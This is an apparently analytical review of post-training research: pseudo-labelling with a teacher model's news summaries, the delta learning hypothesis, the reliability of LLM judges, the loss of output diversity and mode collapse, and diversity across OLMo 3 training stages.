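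With AI feedback, a judge scores each answer, so a bad answer from a strong model can lose. The Sheffield rule always prefers the teacher's summary to the human one, even when the teacher's misreports a council vote and the human's is accurate. The rule removes the need for a judge, and it does little harm if the teacher's summaries are nearly always better than the human ones.

### Learning from a difference in quality

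Geng and colleagues offer an argument that pairs labelled by such a rule can be enough. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Their delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

- the winner is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on the winners hurts the model or at best does nothing;
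- preference tuning on the pairs still makes the model better than the winners.

What matters is then the difference in quality within a pair (the delta), more than how good the winner is.

The clearest demonstration uses a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, and the researchers trained it on answers in which they controlled the number of headings.

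| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings in the model's output, as expected from imitation. DPO on the same answers, paired with slightly worse ones, taught the model that more headings are better. The number rose far beyond anything in the training data, until nearly every word was a heading.

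The effect on real quality was much smaller. The researchers removed every answer from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset judged by GPT-4. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Its average over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT on the preferred answers and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs.

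Another experiment used a labelling method similar to the Sheffield team's. The same 8B model was trained to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, even though some of the 3B model's were probably better. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average by 0.4 points. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it by 1.2.

The best evidence that this works in practice comes from Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues started from the SFT model that precedes Tülu 3 8B. Instead of using strong models and GPT-4o scores, as Tülu 3 did, they took every preferred answer from one small model, such as Qwen 2.5 3B, and every rejected answer from the next size down, such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

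They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. As an illustration, suppose arrows of length one represent the right behaviour and two bad teachers, and the cosines of the angles between the teachers' arrows and the right one are −0.1 and −0.4. Both teachers point slightly the wrong way, so imitating either would do harm. But subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better one's leaves a component of −0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.3 in the right direction, so a student that learns to be more like the first teacher and less like the second improves on this measure.

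This partly supports the Sheffield rule, since it suggests that labels based only on authorship can work even when some are wrong. But the hypothesis is about winners that are no better than the student, and the Sheffield teacher was much stronger than its students, so plain imitation should have helped them anyway. The headings also show that DPO can amplify any consistent difference between winners and losers. That is a risk here because a teacher's news summaries differ from human ones in length, tone and structure as well as in quality.

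### News summaries

The next table gives the win rates after training on the teacher's summaries. The last row repeats the best result on news without synthetic data, which came from mixed SFT followed by DPO on human comparisons from Reddit.

| Training | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.7% | 83.4% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% | 80.2% | 72.3% |
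| SFT, then KTO | 95.4% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 70.2% |
| ORPO | 96.8% | 82.4% | 76.2% | 71.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 71.9% | 61.4% | 47.5% | 60.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 87.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| No synthetic data: mixed SFT, then DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 66.9% |

Llama scored 83.37% on news after SFT alone, the highest news score in the table and 15 points above the best result without a teacher. OLMo's best news score rose only 5 points with the teacher, and its Reddit score fell 8 points.

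Preference tuning added almost nothing to SFT on the teacher's summaries. On news, DPO lowered Llama's score by 5 points and raised OLMo's by 2, while KTO and ORPO changed the scores by 1 point or less. Nearly all the gain therefore came from imitating the teacher. Preference tuning may add little because, after SFT, the student already writes like the teacher and would rarely produce anything like the human summaries it is being trained to avoid.

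In the first version of the study, Karouzos and colleagues say that pseudo-labelling sharply reduces the variation between models. The scores for Llama and OLMo mostly show the opposite. On news, the two models were 3 points apart after SFT on Reddit summaries and 13 points apart after SFT on the teacher's summaries. With DPO, the difference was 16 points for source-only training, 6 for pseudo-labelling and less than 2 for mixed SFT. Llama may have gained more because the teacher is from the same model family, which could make its text easier to imitate, but no experiment tested this.

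PPO is the clear exception. It started from students that had learned to write good news summaries and lowered their scores by 22 points for Llama and 10 for OLMo. Llama's Reddit score is uncertain. The text of the first version gives 31.87%, which is 29.55 points below the news score of 61.42%, but its results table gives 71.87%, which is 10.45 points above. The revised version's table keeps the 10.45-point gap, so 71.87% is probably right and 31.87% a typo.

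The reward model may be part of the problem. It learned from pairs in which a machine wrote every preferred summary and a person wrote every rejected one, so it could get the labels right just by recognising machine-written text. A reward model that does this will score all the student's summaries highly once the student writes like the teacher, and the remaining differences between scores may mean little. But GRPO also used a reward model trained on these pairs and lost only 2 to 3 points on news, so PPO must have had another problem as well.

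### Cooking questions

The results for question answering are less consistent. The first row shows SFT on human cooking answers, and the other rows use the teacher's answers.

| Training | Llama: engineering | Llama: cooking | OLMo: engineering | OLMo: cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 63.8% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| SFT | 72.8% | 76.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.8% | 75.5% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
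| SFT, then KTO | 72.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| ORPO | 72.8% | 76.2% | 72.9% | 65.8% |
| SFT, then PPO | 67.8% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 64.6% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Replacing human cooking answers with the teacher's answers raised Llama's cooking score by 11 points but left OLMo's unchanged at 66.7%. OLMo improved by more than 10 points on engineering questions, even though all the new training answers were about cooking.

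The ranking of the online methods also reversed on cooking. GRPO, which had nearly matched SFT on news, lowered Llama's cooking score from 76.0% to 62.4%, about what it had reached with engineering data alone. PPO lowered Llama's score less and gave OLMo its best cooking score. Because the ranking differed between tasks, a team could not predict from these runs which online method would suit its own data.

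### Requests about violence

On the safety task, most of the models trained on pseudo-labels scored close to perfect. Llama with KTO passed OpenAI's moderation check on 95.5% of requests about violence, compared with 32.9% for the base model. The table shows OLMo's results.

| Training of OLMo on the teacher's answers | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| SFT | 99.8% | 95.6% |
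| SFT, then DPO | 74.5% | 63.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 99.8% | 96.0% |

These scores are probably high because the teacher had instructions to decline, which made its answers much safer to copy than the dataset's own. The students' refusals also transferred well to cybercrime, a topic this training data did not cover, where the students passed even more often. But the moderation check tests only for harmful content, so it can't show whether the answers were as helpful as the teacher's instructions required.

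DPO cut OLMo's score on violence from 95.64% to 63.14%. One possible cause is that the DPO loss can fall even while the winning answer becomes less likely. Some of the dataset's original answers were safe, but the rule still marked them as losers. When both answers in a pair decline the request, lowering the probability of the losing answer can also lower the probability of wording they share. The KTO and ORPO losses guard against this, and neither method reduced safety. Tracking the winning answers' probabilities during training would test this explanation.

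PPO was an exception here too. After SFT on the teacher's answers, OLMo did 4 points worse on violence than on cybercrime. After PPO, it did 12.4 points better on violence, almost the same as the base model's difference of 12.3 points. Either PPO erased most of what SFT had taught, or the run did not start from the SFT model. OLMo's other PPO runs on this task had similar gaps, so the starting checkpoint is worth checking.

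### Testing whether the teacher or the domain mattered

The teacher's news summaries differ from the human Reddit data in both the strength of the writer and the subject. To separate these effects, the Sheffield team also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts and trained Llama on those summaries. On news, Llama trained on this synthetic Reddit data won 44.15% of comparisons after SFT and 62.88% with DPO, compared with 83.37% and 78.50% when trained on the teacher's news summaries. The stronger writer therefore doesn't explain the gain on its own, which suggests that the training text has to come from the target domain.

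But the Reddit scores don't fit that conclusion. The next table compares all four kinds of SFT data.

| SFT data for Llama | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries of Reddit posts | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Human summaries of news | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 95.7% | 83.4% |

Relevance to the domain does not appear to be the main cause. On Reddit, the model trained on the teacher's Reddit summaries scored 72.41%, while the model trained on the teacher's news summaries scored 95.70% despite having seen no Reddit posts in training. Training on human summaries produced the same pattern with a smaller gap.

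Comparing odds is fairer than comparing win rates, because a win rate that is already high has less room to rise. Training on the teacher's news summaries instead of its Reddit summaries multiplied the odds of beating the reference by about 8.5 on Reddit and 6.3 on news. The news summaries therefore helped at least as much on Reddit as on news. They seem to have taught Llama a way of summarising that scores well with the judge in both domains.

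Length is one possible explanation. News articles in these datasets are more than twice as long as Reddit posts, so the teacher's summaries of them may be longer and more detailed, and a student trained on them may then write fuller summaries of everything. In one of the study's three printed examples, a travel article about the Greek island of Kefalonia, the human summary has 50 words. The DPO model trained on Reddit comparisons wrote 35, and the DPO model trained on the teacher's data wrote 100. The model trained on the teacher's data also wrote the longest summary in the other two examples. The team chose these examples to illustrate something else, so the lengths may not be typical.

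Longer summaries can be better, but a model acting as judge may favour them more than people do, as GPT-4 did in Rafailov and colleagues' tests. The Sheffield prompt calls for a precise and concise summary, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it. Comparing summaries of equal length, or having the teacher write short news summaries and long Reddit ones, would show how much of the gain depends on length.

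### A tenth of the data

Pseudo-labelling also had more data. The news dataset has 287,000 articles, about three times the 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama again on a tenth of the synthetic news data to see whether the amount of data mattered.

| Method | Reddit: all data | Reddit: a tenth | News: all data | News: a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.7% | 92.8% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
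| DPO | 95.8% | 96.3% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| KTO | 95.4% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| ORPO | 96.8% | 92.3% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

On news, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. A team with a similar task could therefore have the teacher summarise fewer than 30,000 articles and expect about the same result. The largest losses were on Reddit, where SFT fell by 3 points and ORPO by 4.5.

Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that domain relevance affects the method's results more than the amount of data does. The test shows that the amount matters little, but it can't show that relevance is the cause, since every run in the table used news summaries. It also rules out one explanation for the puzzle in the previous comparison. A tenth of the teacher's news summaries still gave 92.8% on Reddit, so the advantage of the news summaries over the teacher's Reddit summaries did not come from a larger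 dataset.

The student may have learned quickly because it was mainly picking up a style. Llama was already capable of reading comprehension but lacked a consistent style for summaries. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach that, although the team did not test amounts smaller than a tenth of the data.

### How far the judge can be trusted

To check their labelling rule, Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge 200 synthetic pairs from each of two tasks. It chose the teacher's text over the human text in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. They conclude that the rule gives a reliable training signal. Filtering with GPT-5-nano would have removed only 7 of the 200 news pairs and 5 of the cooking pairs, so if its choices are right, leaving the pairs unfiltered did little harm.

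The check is circular, however, because GPT-5-nano also scores the students, usually against the same kind of human text. A student that copies the teacher closely should win nearly as often as the teacher does. High win rates then show that the student has learned to write like the teacher and that GPT-5-nano rates that style highly. If GPT-5-nano tends to favour machine-written prose, that bias would raise both its agreement with the labels and the students' scores.

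The student's summaries probably deserve some of this preference. CNN/DailyMail's human summaries are weak, as OpenAI's labellers found, and a 70-billion-parameter model could easily write better ones. But beating weak references 83% of the time is a limited achievement, and it doesn't show how the student would do against a professional editor.

The team also considered whether the judge accounts for how well an answer suits its audience. The ordinary prompt for cooking questions asks only which response is more helpful. A second, domain-aware prompt tells GPT-5-nano to act as a culinary critic and consider whether the information is accurate and useful, and whether the answer sounds like a professional cook. It asks for common kitchen terms and warns against engineering jargon.

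This prompt targets the fault the team had seen in models trained on engineering answers, which explained roasting vegetables in terms of smoke and flare-ups. The pseudo-labelled DPO model avoids that fault. It answers the same question by saying that the vegetables form a mirepoix (a mix of diced celery, carrots and onions) that flavours the turkey and keeps it moist, but it doesn't address the user's idea of using string beans instead. A judge looking for culinary language could reward this answer and miss the omission. GPT-5-nano is the judge under both prompts, so any general bias toward the teacher's prose could affect both sets of scores.

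Only people can provide an independent check, and the team used five volunteers, three for each question-answering domain. The volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers per domain, with one answer in each pair from a model and the other from the forum. They could declare a tie, but the agreement figures exclude ties.

| | Engineering | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of each volunteer with GPT-5-nano | 78%, 73%, 62% | 75%, 80%, 62% |
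| The same, corrected for chance ($\kappa$) | 0.55, 0.23, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 |
| Average agreement between volunteers | 69% | 77% |
| The same, corrected for chance ($\kappa$) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two judges actually achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both judges kept their overall preferences but chose independently. The volunteer who agreed with GPT-5-nano on 80% of cooking pairs has a $\kappa$ of only 0.30, which implies a $p_e$ of about 71%. A $p_e$ this high occurs when both judges pick the same kind of answer most of the time, and that general preference would produce much of the 80% agreement anyway.

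GPT-5-nano agreed with the volunteers about as well as they agreed with each other, so on this task it is a reasonable substitute for one more volunteer. But the volunteers were not required to know anything about cooking or engineering, and their agreement with each other was low after correcting for chance. The 60 pairs in each domain also came from several training methods, so there are too few from any one method to show whether GPT-5-nano overrates students that imitate the teacher.

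The volunteers judged no summaries, although the gain on news was the pseudo-labelling result that most needed checking. Kirk et al. and Rafailov et al. had compared judges with people on summaries, but their judge was GPT-4, and none of their models was trained on a teacher's news summaries. Llama's score of 83.37% on news therefore depends only on GPT-5-nano's judgements.

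## What pseudo-labelling did to the variety of summaries

Win rate doesn't measure whether a model can summarise an article in more than one way, so Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama-3.1-8B model from the summarisation task write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at temperature 1.0. They scored each set of 16 for variety in meaning, wording (EAD) and logic, then averaged the scores over the articles. The students trained on the teacher's summaries had the highest win rates on news, but most of them produced 16 almost identical summaries of an article.

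### Diversity by strategy and objective

The first table gives semantic diversity.

| Training data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, preferences from Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
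| Teacher's news summaries (pseudo-labelling) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A semantic diversity of 0.07 means an average similarity of 0.93. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different outputs. If every pair of summaries were equally similar, a semantic diversity of 0.46 would correspond to about 6.4 different summaries out of 16, 0.30 to about 3.9, and 0.07 to about 1.5.

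The second table gives wording first and logic second (above 1, contradictions outweigh entailments).

| Training data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.86 / 1.08 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 1.07 | 0.76 / 1.01 | 0.63 / 1.07 | 0.68 / 1.08 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 0.87 / 1.10 | 0.72 / 1.05 | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.76 / 1.07 | 0.76 / 1.09 |
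| SFT on news | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.77 / 1.10 | 0.75 / 1.10 |
| Teacher's news summaries | 0.51 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.93 | 0.62 / 0.95 |

Wording also became less varied after pseudo-labelling, though far less than meaning did. Some of this drop may come from length, since the student trained on the teacher's data seems to write longer summaries and EAD corrects for length only weakly. Length could affect semantic diversity too, because a 35-word summary has room for only some of an article's main points, while a 100-word one can include most of them. Karouzos and colleagues did not compare summaries of equal length, but in their later study of the OLMo 3 models they found that output length did not explain which models were more varied.

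### Where the variety went

SFT on the teacher's summaries had already reduced semantic diversity to 0.07. DPO and KTO left it at that level, so the offline preference stage caused almost none of the drop. ORPO, whose loss is mostly SFT on the winning answers, ended at 0.08.

In the most useful comparison, SFT on human news summaries gave 0.30 and SFT on the teacher's gave 0.07. The base model, articles and loss were the same, so the difference must come from the summaries. The teacher's three summaries per article probably differed little from each other, because otherwise the student should have learned more about variation from them than from the single human summary.

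Training on human news summaries also reduced variety, from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit to 0.30, while the win rate on news rose from 36% to 55%. Some of the variety at 0.46 therefore probably came from the inconsistency of a model that had never trained on news summaries, so 0.30 is a fairer baseline for judging the teacher's effect.

The effect of preference tuning on variety depended on the data used for SFT. After SFT on Reddit, DPO nearly halved semantic diversity and PPO reduced it even more, while KTO barely changed it. After SFT on news, no objective changed semantic diversity by more than 0.01, even though GRPO raised the win rate by 8 points.

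The online methods, PPO and GRPO, must have made the summaries more diverse after pseudo-labelling. Their reference policy, the student after SFT on the teacher's summaries, had a semantic diversity of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues write that these methods "retain" more diversity than the offline methods. They credit training on the student's own answers and the KL penalty, which should limit how far the student moves towards the teacher's templates. But a KL penalty would work against any increase in diversity over the reference policy.

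PPO's increase in diversity may partly be a result of training damaging the model, since its win rate on news fell by 22 points and a less reliable model can produce more varied text. That explanation doesn't fit GRPO, which lost only 3 points. The online runs also may not have started from the SFT model as described, a doubt that PPO's safety results had already raised. Measuring diversity at several points during GRPO training would show whether it rose from 0.07.

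If the GRPO result holds up, it is the study's best combination of win rate and diversity. The model won 80% of comparisons on news and was more than three times as varied as the student trained with SFT alone. It did better on both measures than mixed SFT followed by DPO, the best method without a teacher, which won 68.5% and had a semantic diversity of 0.21. However, the researchers measured win rates at a temperature of 0.7 and diversity at 1.0, so anyone using these models at 0.7 would see less variety than the table shows.

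### How SFT copies a narrow distribution

SFT is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a summary $y$ of article $x$ appears in the teacher's data. With plenty of data, the average SFT loss for that article is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

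where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the teacher's summaries, a measure of how spread out they are. The student can't change $H(p)$. It can only reduce the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the student gives every summary the same probability as the teacher's data does. A perfect student therefore copies how varied the teacher's summaries are as well as what they contain.

Suppose human summaries of council news open with the decision 40% of the time, the cost 30%, the public reaction 20% and a quotation 10%. The exponential of the entropy is 3.6, so the openings are about as varied as an even choice among three or four. If a teacher's summaries open with the decision 95% of the time and the cost 5%, the figure is 1.2. A student trained with SFT on the teacher's summaries would be more repetitive than one trained on the human summaries, even though both had learned their data correctly.

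The Sheffield team's sampling settings narrowed the teacher's text further. They used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 69%, 26% and 5%. The first two words already exceed 90%, so the third is dropped and the others rise to 73% and 27%. A student that learns these probabilities well will almost never write the third word, even when sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

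Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the students overfit to the teacher's recurring templates. Testing this requires the teacher's own semantic diversity on the same articles, which they do not report. If the teacher also scored about 0.07, the students copied it faithfully, and the training text would need to be more varied. If it scored 0.20, the students lost variety that was in their data, and the training procedure would need fixing. The team could calculate the teacher's diversity without generating new summaries, because it already has up to three from the teacher for each training article.

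The closest available figures come from Karouzos and colleagues' OLMo 3 study, which used the same embedding model and also took 16 samples per article, but at a temperature of 0.6. On CNN/DailyMail, semantic diversity was 0.279 for the 7B base model and 0.072 for the final Instruct version. The Sheffield teacher is also an instruction-tuned model, and the students learned from text it generated at a similar temperature. A score near 0.07 may therefore be normal for such models on news articles, in which case the students reproduced their teacher's low diversity. The comparison is rough, though, because the teacher is ten times the size of OLMo 3 7B and comes from another model family.

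Human variety is also unknown, since one summary per article can't show how much sixteen people would differ.

### Three articles that become "The article discusses"

Karouzos and colleagues also found that the student trained on the teacher's data used the same template for unrelated articles. A summary that follows it opens with "The article discusses", then covers what the author argues, advises or describes, and often adds the article's recommendations. They print summaries of three articles, using DPO for both models.

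- **A review of food trends.** The model trained on Reddit comparisons wrote that some food fads are worth trying and "others are bonkers", and told the reader to avoid activated charcoal. The model trained on the teacher's data wrote that the article discusses the latest food trends and that the author advises against detoxing with charcoal.
- **A travel article about Kefalonia.** The Reddit-trained model called the island remarkably unspoilt and mentioned a stray cat named Arthur. The other model wrote that the article discusses the island, that the author describes a villa, the cat and a wildfire, and that the article recommends a harbour and a restaurant.
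- **An opinion column on video technology in football.** The human summary is mainly about a missed handball that cost Celtic a place in the Scottish Cup final. The Reddit-trained model wrote about Frank Lampard's disallowed goal at the 2010 World Cup. The other model wrote that the article discusses FIFA's reluctance to adopt video technology and that the author argues in favour of it. Neither model mentioned the Celtic match.

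The researchers value the distinct voices in the Reddit-trained model's summaries. Phrasing such as "the author advises against" also has an advantage, because it makes clear whose opinion the reader is getting, whereas "Avoid activated charcoal" presents the advice without attributing it to anyone.

The full frame appears in about 10% of the student's summaries, 10.5% of the teacher's, 0.2% of those written by people, and 0.2% of those from source-trained models. The student uses it about fifty times as often as people do, but no more often than its teacher. This is evidence that the student copied the teacher's habits accurately rather than exaggerating them.

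Only about one summary in ten follows the full frame, so the three examples are not typical. All three articles are also features or opinion pieces with a visible author. "The author argues" suits a summary of a column but would be odd in a summary of a court report. The frame may be common for columns and rare for ordinary news. Counting it separately for each type of article would show whether it is.

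The frame makes summaries of different articles alike, but the diversity table measures how much summaries of the same article differ. The frame is also too rare to explain the low scores in the table. If the student used it for a tenth of the articles and wrote sixteen identical summaries of each one, the other articles would still have to average only 0.078 in semantic diversity for the overall score to be 0.07. The student must therefore repeat itself on almost all articles, including those where it doesn't use the frame.

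The team could have calculated an across-input score from the summaries it already had, but semantic diversity would probably not detect a template, because summaries of a Greek island and a football column have different meanings even if they open with the same phrase. Counting repeated phrases is a better way to find a template.

### One round of distillation and recursive model collapse

Karouzos and colleagues compare their result with evidence that training on generated text removes rare content. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe this effect as part of model collapse, which they studied by training each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. The models at first lose the rare content in the tails of the original distribution. Later they converge on a distribution that hardly resembles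 the original and often has much less variety.

Chance alone can make summaries less varied when models train on other models' output. Suppose 1 summary in 100 opens with a quotation, and a model trains on 100 summaries. There is a 37% chance that none of them opens that way. If none does, a model that reproduces its training data exactly will never open with a quotation, and neither will any model trained on its output. As each new model trains on the previous one's output, other openings disappear in the same way until only one is left. Models also make errors when they fit their data, and these errors pass to later models.

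Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small Meta language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and these continuations became the next model's training data. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text clearly worse when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it in each generation. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

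The Sheffield experiment has only one such step. No model trained on a student's output, so errors could not build up over generations. Losing rare content by chance also probably mattered little, because there were up to three summaries of each of 287,000 articles. The variety was more likely missing from the start, because the teacher's summaries were alike and the sampling settings removed its less likely wording.

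*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that researchers use "model collapse" to mean either growing error on the original data or shrinking variety in what the model generates. Only the second resembles what happened to the Sheffield student models, whose win rates rose as the variety of their summaries fell, so "mode collapse" is the better term here.

The comparison would be more relevant if a team trained new students on the current students' summaries. Each generation would then learn from text that was already narrow, and sampling at a temperature below 1 would narrow it again. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes training each generation only on the previous model's output from training it on a mixture that includes real data. Keeping real data helps, and *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation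 Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real and generated data prevented complete collapse.

The Sheffield procedure instead always uses the human summaries as the losing answers, so preference tuning pushes the student away from them. The team did not try SFT on a mixture of human and teacher summaries of news. That would be a natural next experiment because it might preserve some variety while keeping much of the gain in win rate.

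### Whether summaries of one article should differ

Most people who ask for a summary read only one, so they won't notice that fifteen others would have been nearly the same. They may prefer a tool that gives the same answer twice. Karouzos and colleagues say that lower logical diversity is desirable in summarisation because it suggests the model retrieves facts consistently. The logical diversity score fell from 1.10 after SFT on human news summaries to 0.88 after SFT on the teacher's summaries, so the student's summaries contradicted each other less.

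The logical score measures whether the summaries agree with each other, not whether they are accurate. If an article reports that a council rejected a bridge and all sixteen summaries say it approved one, the score will be excellent. The researchers did not check the summaries against the articles for factual errors. A fixed structure may also improve the score without making the facts more reliable. In their OLMo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one summary with the first sentence of another, and so on through the summaries. If they did the same here, a model that always presents its points in the same order would have an advantage.

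Repetition is a problem when someone needs several different summaries. Best-of-N sampling helps little when all sixteen candidates are nearly identical, and GRPO has no training signal when every summary in a group earns the same reward. If an editor rejects a summary because it omits the Celtic match, the next attempt will probably omit it too.

Sameness across articles is more visible to ordinary readers than sameness among summaries of one article, because a news site shows them only one summary of each. Someone who reads twenty summaries a day would not be bothered by the low scores in the table, but might well tire of "The article discusses". For a news service, the frequency of such phrases may therefore matter more than per-input diversity.

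Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for tasks that need high reliability and advise against it for creative ones. They describe mixed SFT as a balance between variety and performance on the target domain. They warn that widespread use of pseudo-labelled models could make machine-written content more uniform and reduce "cognitive diversity" in creative or exploratory work. They also warn that a student model may amplify its teacher's biases. For high-stakes uses, they want people to check the outputs, because a student model can confidently imitate the style of a domain without getting the facts right.

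The advice about creative tasks is reasonable but goes beyond the experiment, which measured diversity only in summaries and only with Llama. The advice about reliability also goes beyond the evidence, which shows that pseudo-labelled students are consistent and that GPT-5-nano rates their summaries favourably, but not that the summaries are accurate. A team that needs accurate summaries would still have to test for accuracy.

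In the later study, Karouzos and colleagues also recommend against learning from only one or two teachers when variety matters, and suggest using several models with different training. The pseudo-labelling experiment used one teacher with one prompt for each task, so it can't show how much variety a second teacher would restore.

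## Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity in post-training

In the pseudo-labelling experiment, SFT on one teacher's summaries removed most of the variety before preference tuning began. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues looked for the stage at which released models lose variety. The Allen Institute publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of OLMo 3's post-training (all training after pretraining), so the team could compare the stages. They tested 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values.

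### Three routes from one base model

One of the 13 models is the base model. The Allen Institute trained the other 12 from it by three routes.

Think is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Its post-training began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO on about 200,000 pairs made with the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. It used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right, and a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

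Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data were about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Some examples showed the model how to call software functions. DPO used about 260,000 pairs. Many of the prompts were the same as Think's, but the data also included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The reinforcement learning stage was the same as Think's.

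RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. There are six versions, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

The team removed Think's reasoning before measuring anything, so all the scores describe final answers.

### The loss at each stage

The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

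| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both end with about a third of the base model's diversity. The Vendi score for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. According to the study's abstract, Think loses more overall, but Instruct retains slightly less diversity on average and is less varied than Think on 11 of the 15 tasks.

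Individual tasks differ a good deal from the average. In the next table, each group of three numbers gives the changes at SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

| Task | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero: diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70, −8, +11 | −20, −53, −1 | 71% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | −39, +21, −37 | 95% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | −73, −7, +9 | −73, −4, 0 | 105% |
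| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | −49, −9, −4 | 100% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | −65, −11, −1 | 95% |

No stage has the same effect everywhere. DPO removed more than half of the base model's diversity from Instruct's news summaries but made its answers to mathematics problems more varied. Reinforcement learning then made the mathematics answers less varied than they had been before DPO.

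Wording often became more varied during post-training, while meaning became less varied. For stories, Think's wording diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording score may have started low because base models tend to repeat their own phrases in long texts. The pseudo-labelled summaries, by contrast, lost variety in both wording and meaning.

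### Why the data seem to matter

SFT affected Think and Instruct differently, removing 62% of the diversity in one and 38% in the other. This suggests that the training objective alone doesn't determine how much diversity a model loses. The difference could come from the data, since SFT teaches a model to reproduce the spread of its examples, and two related teachers probably give similar answers.

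However, Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the original diversity left, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. The figure of −38 therefore combines a large loss before Instruct's SFT with a partial recovery during it.

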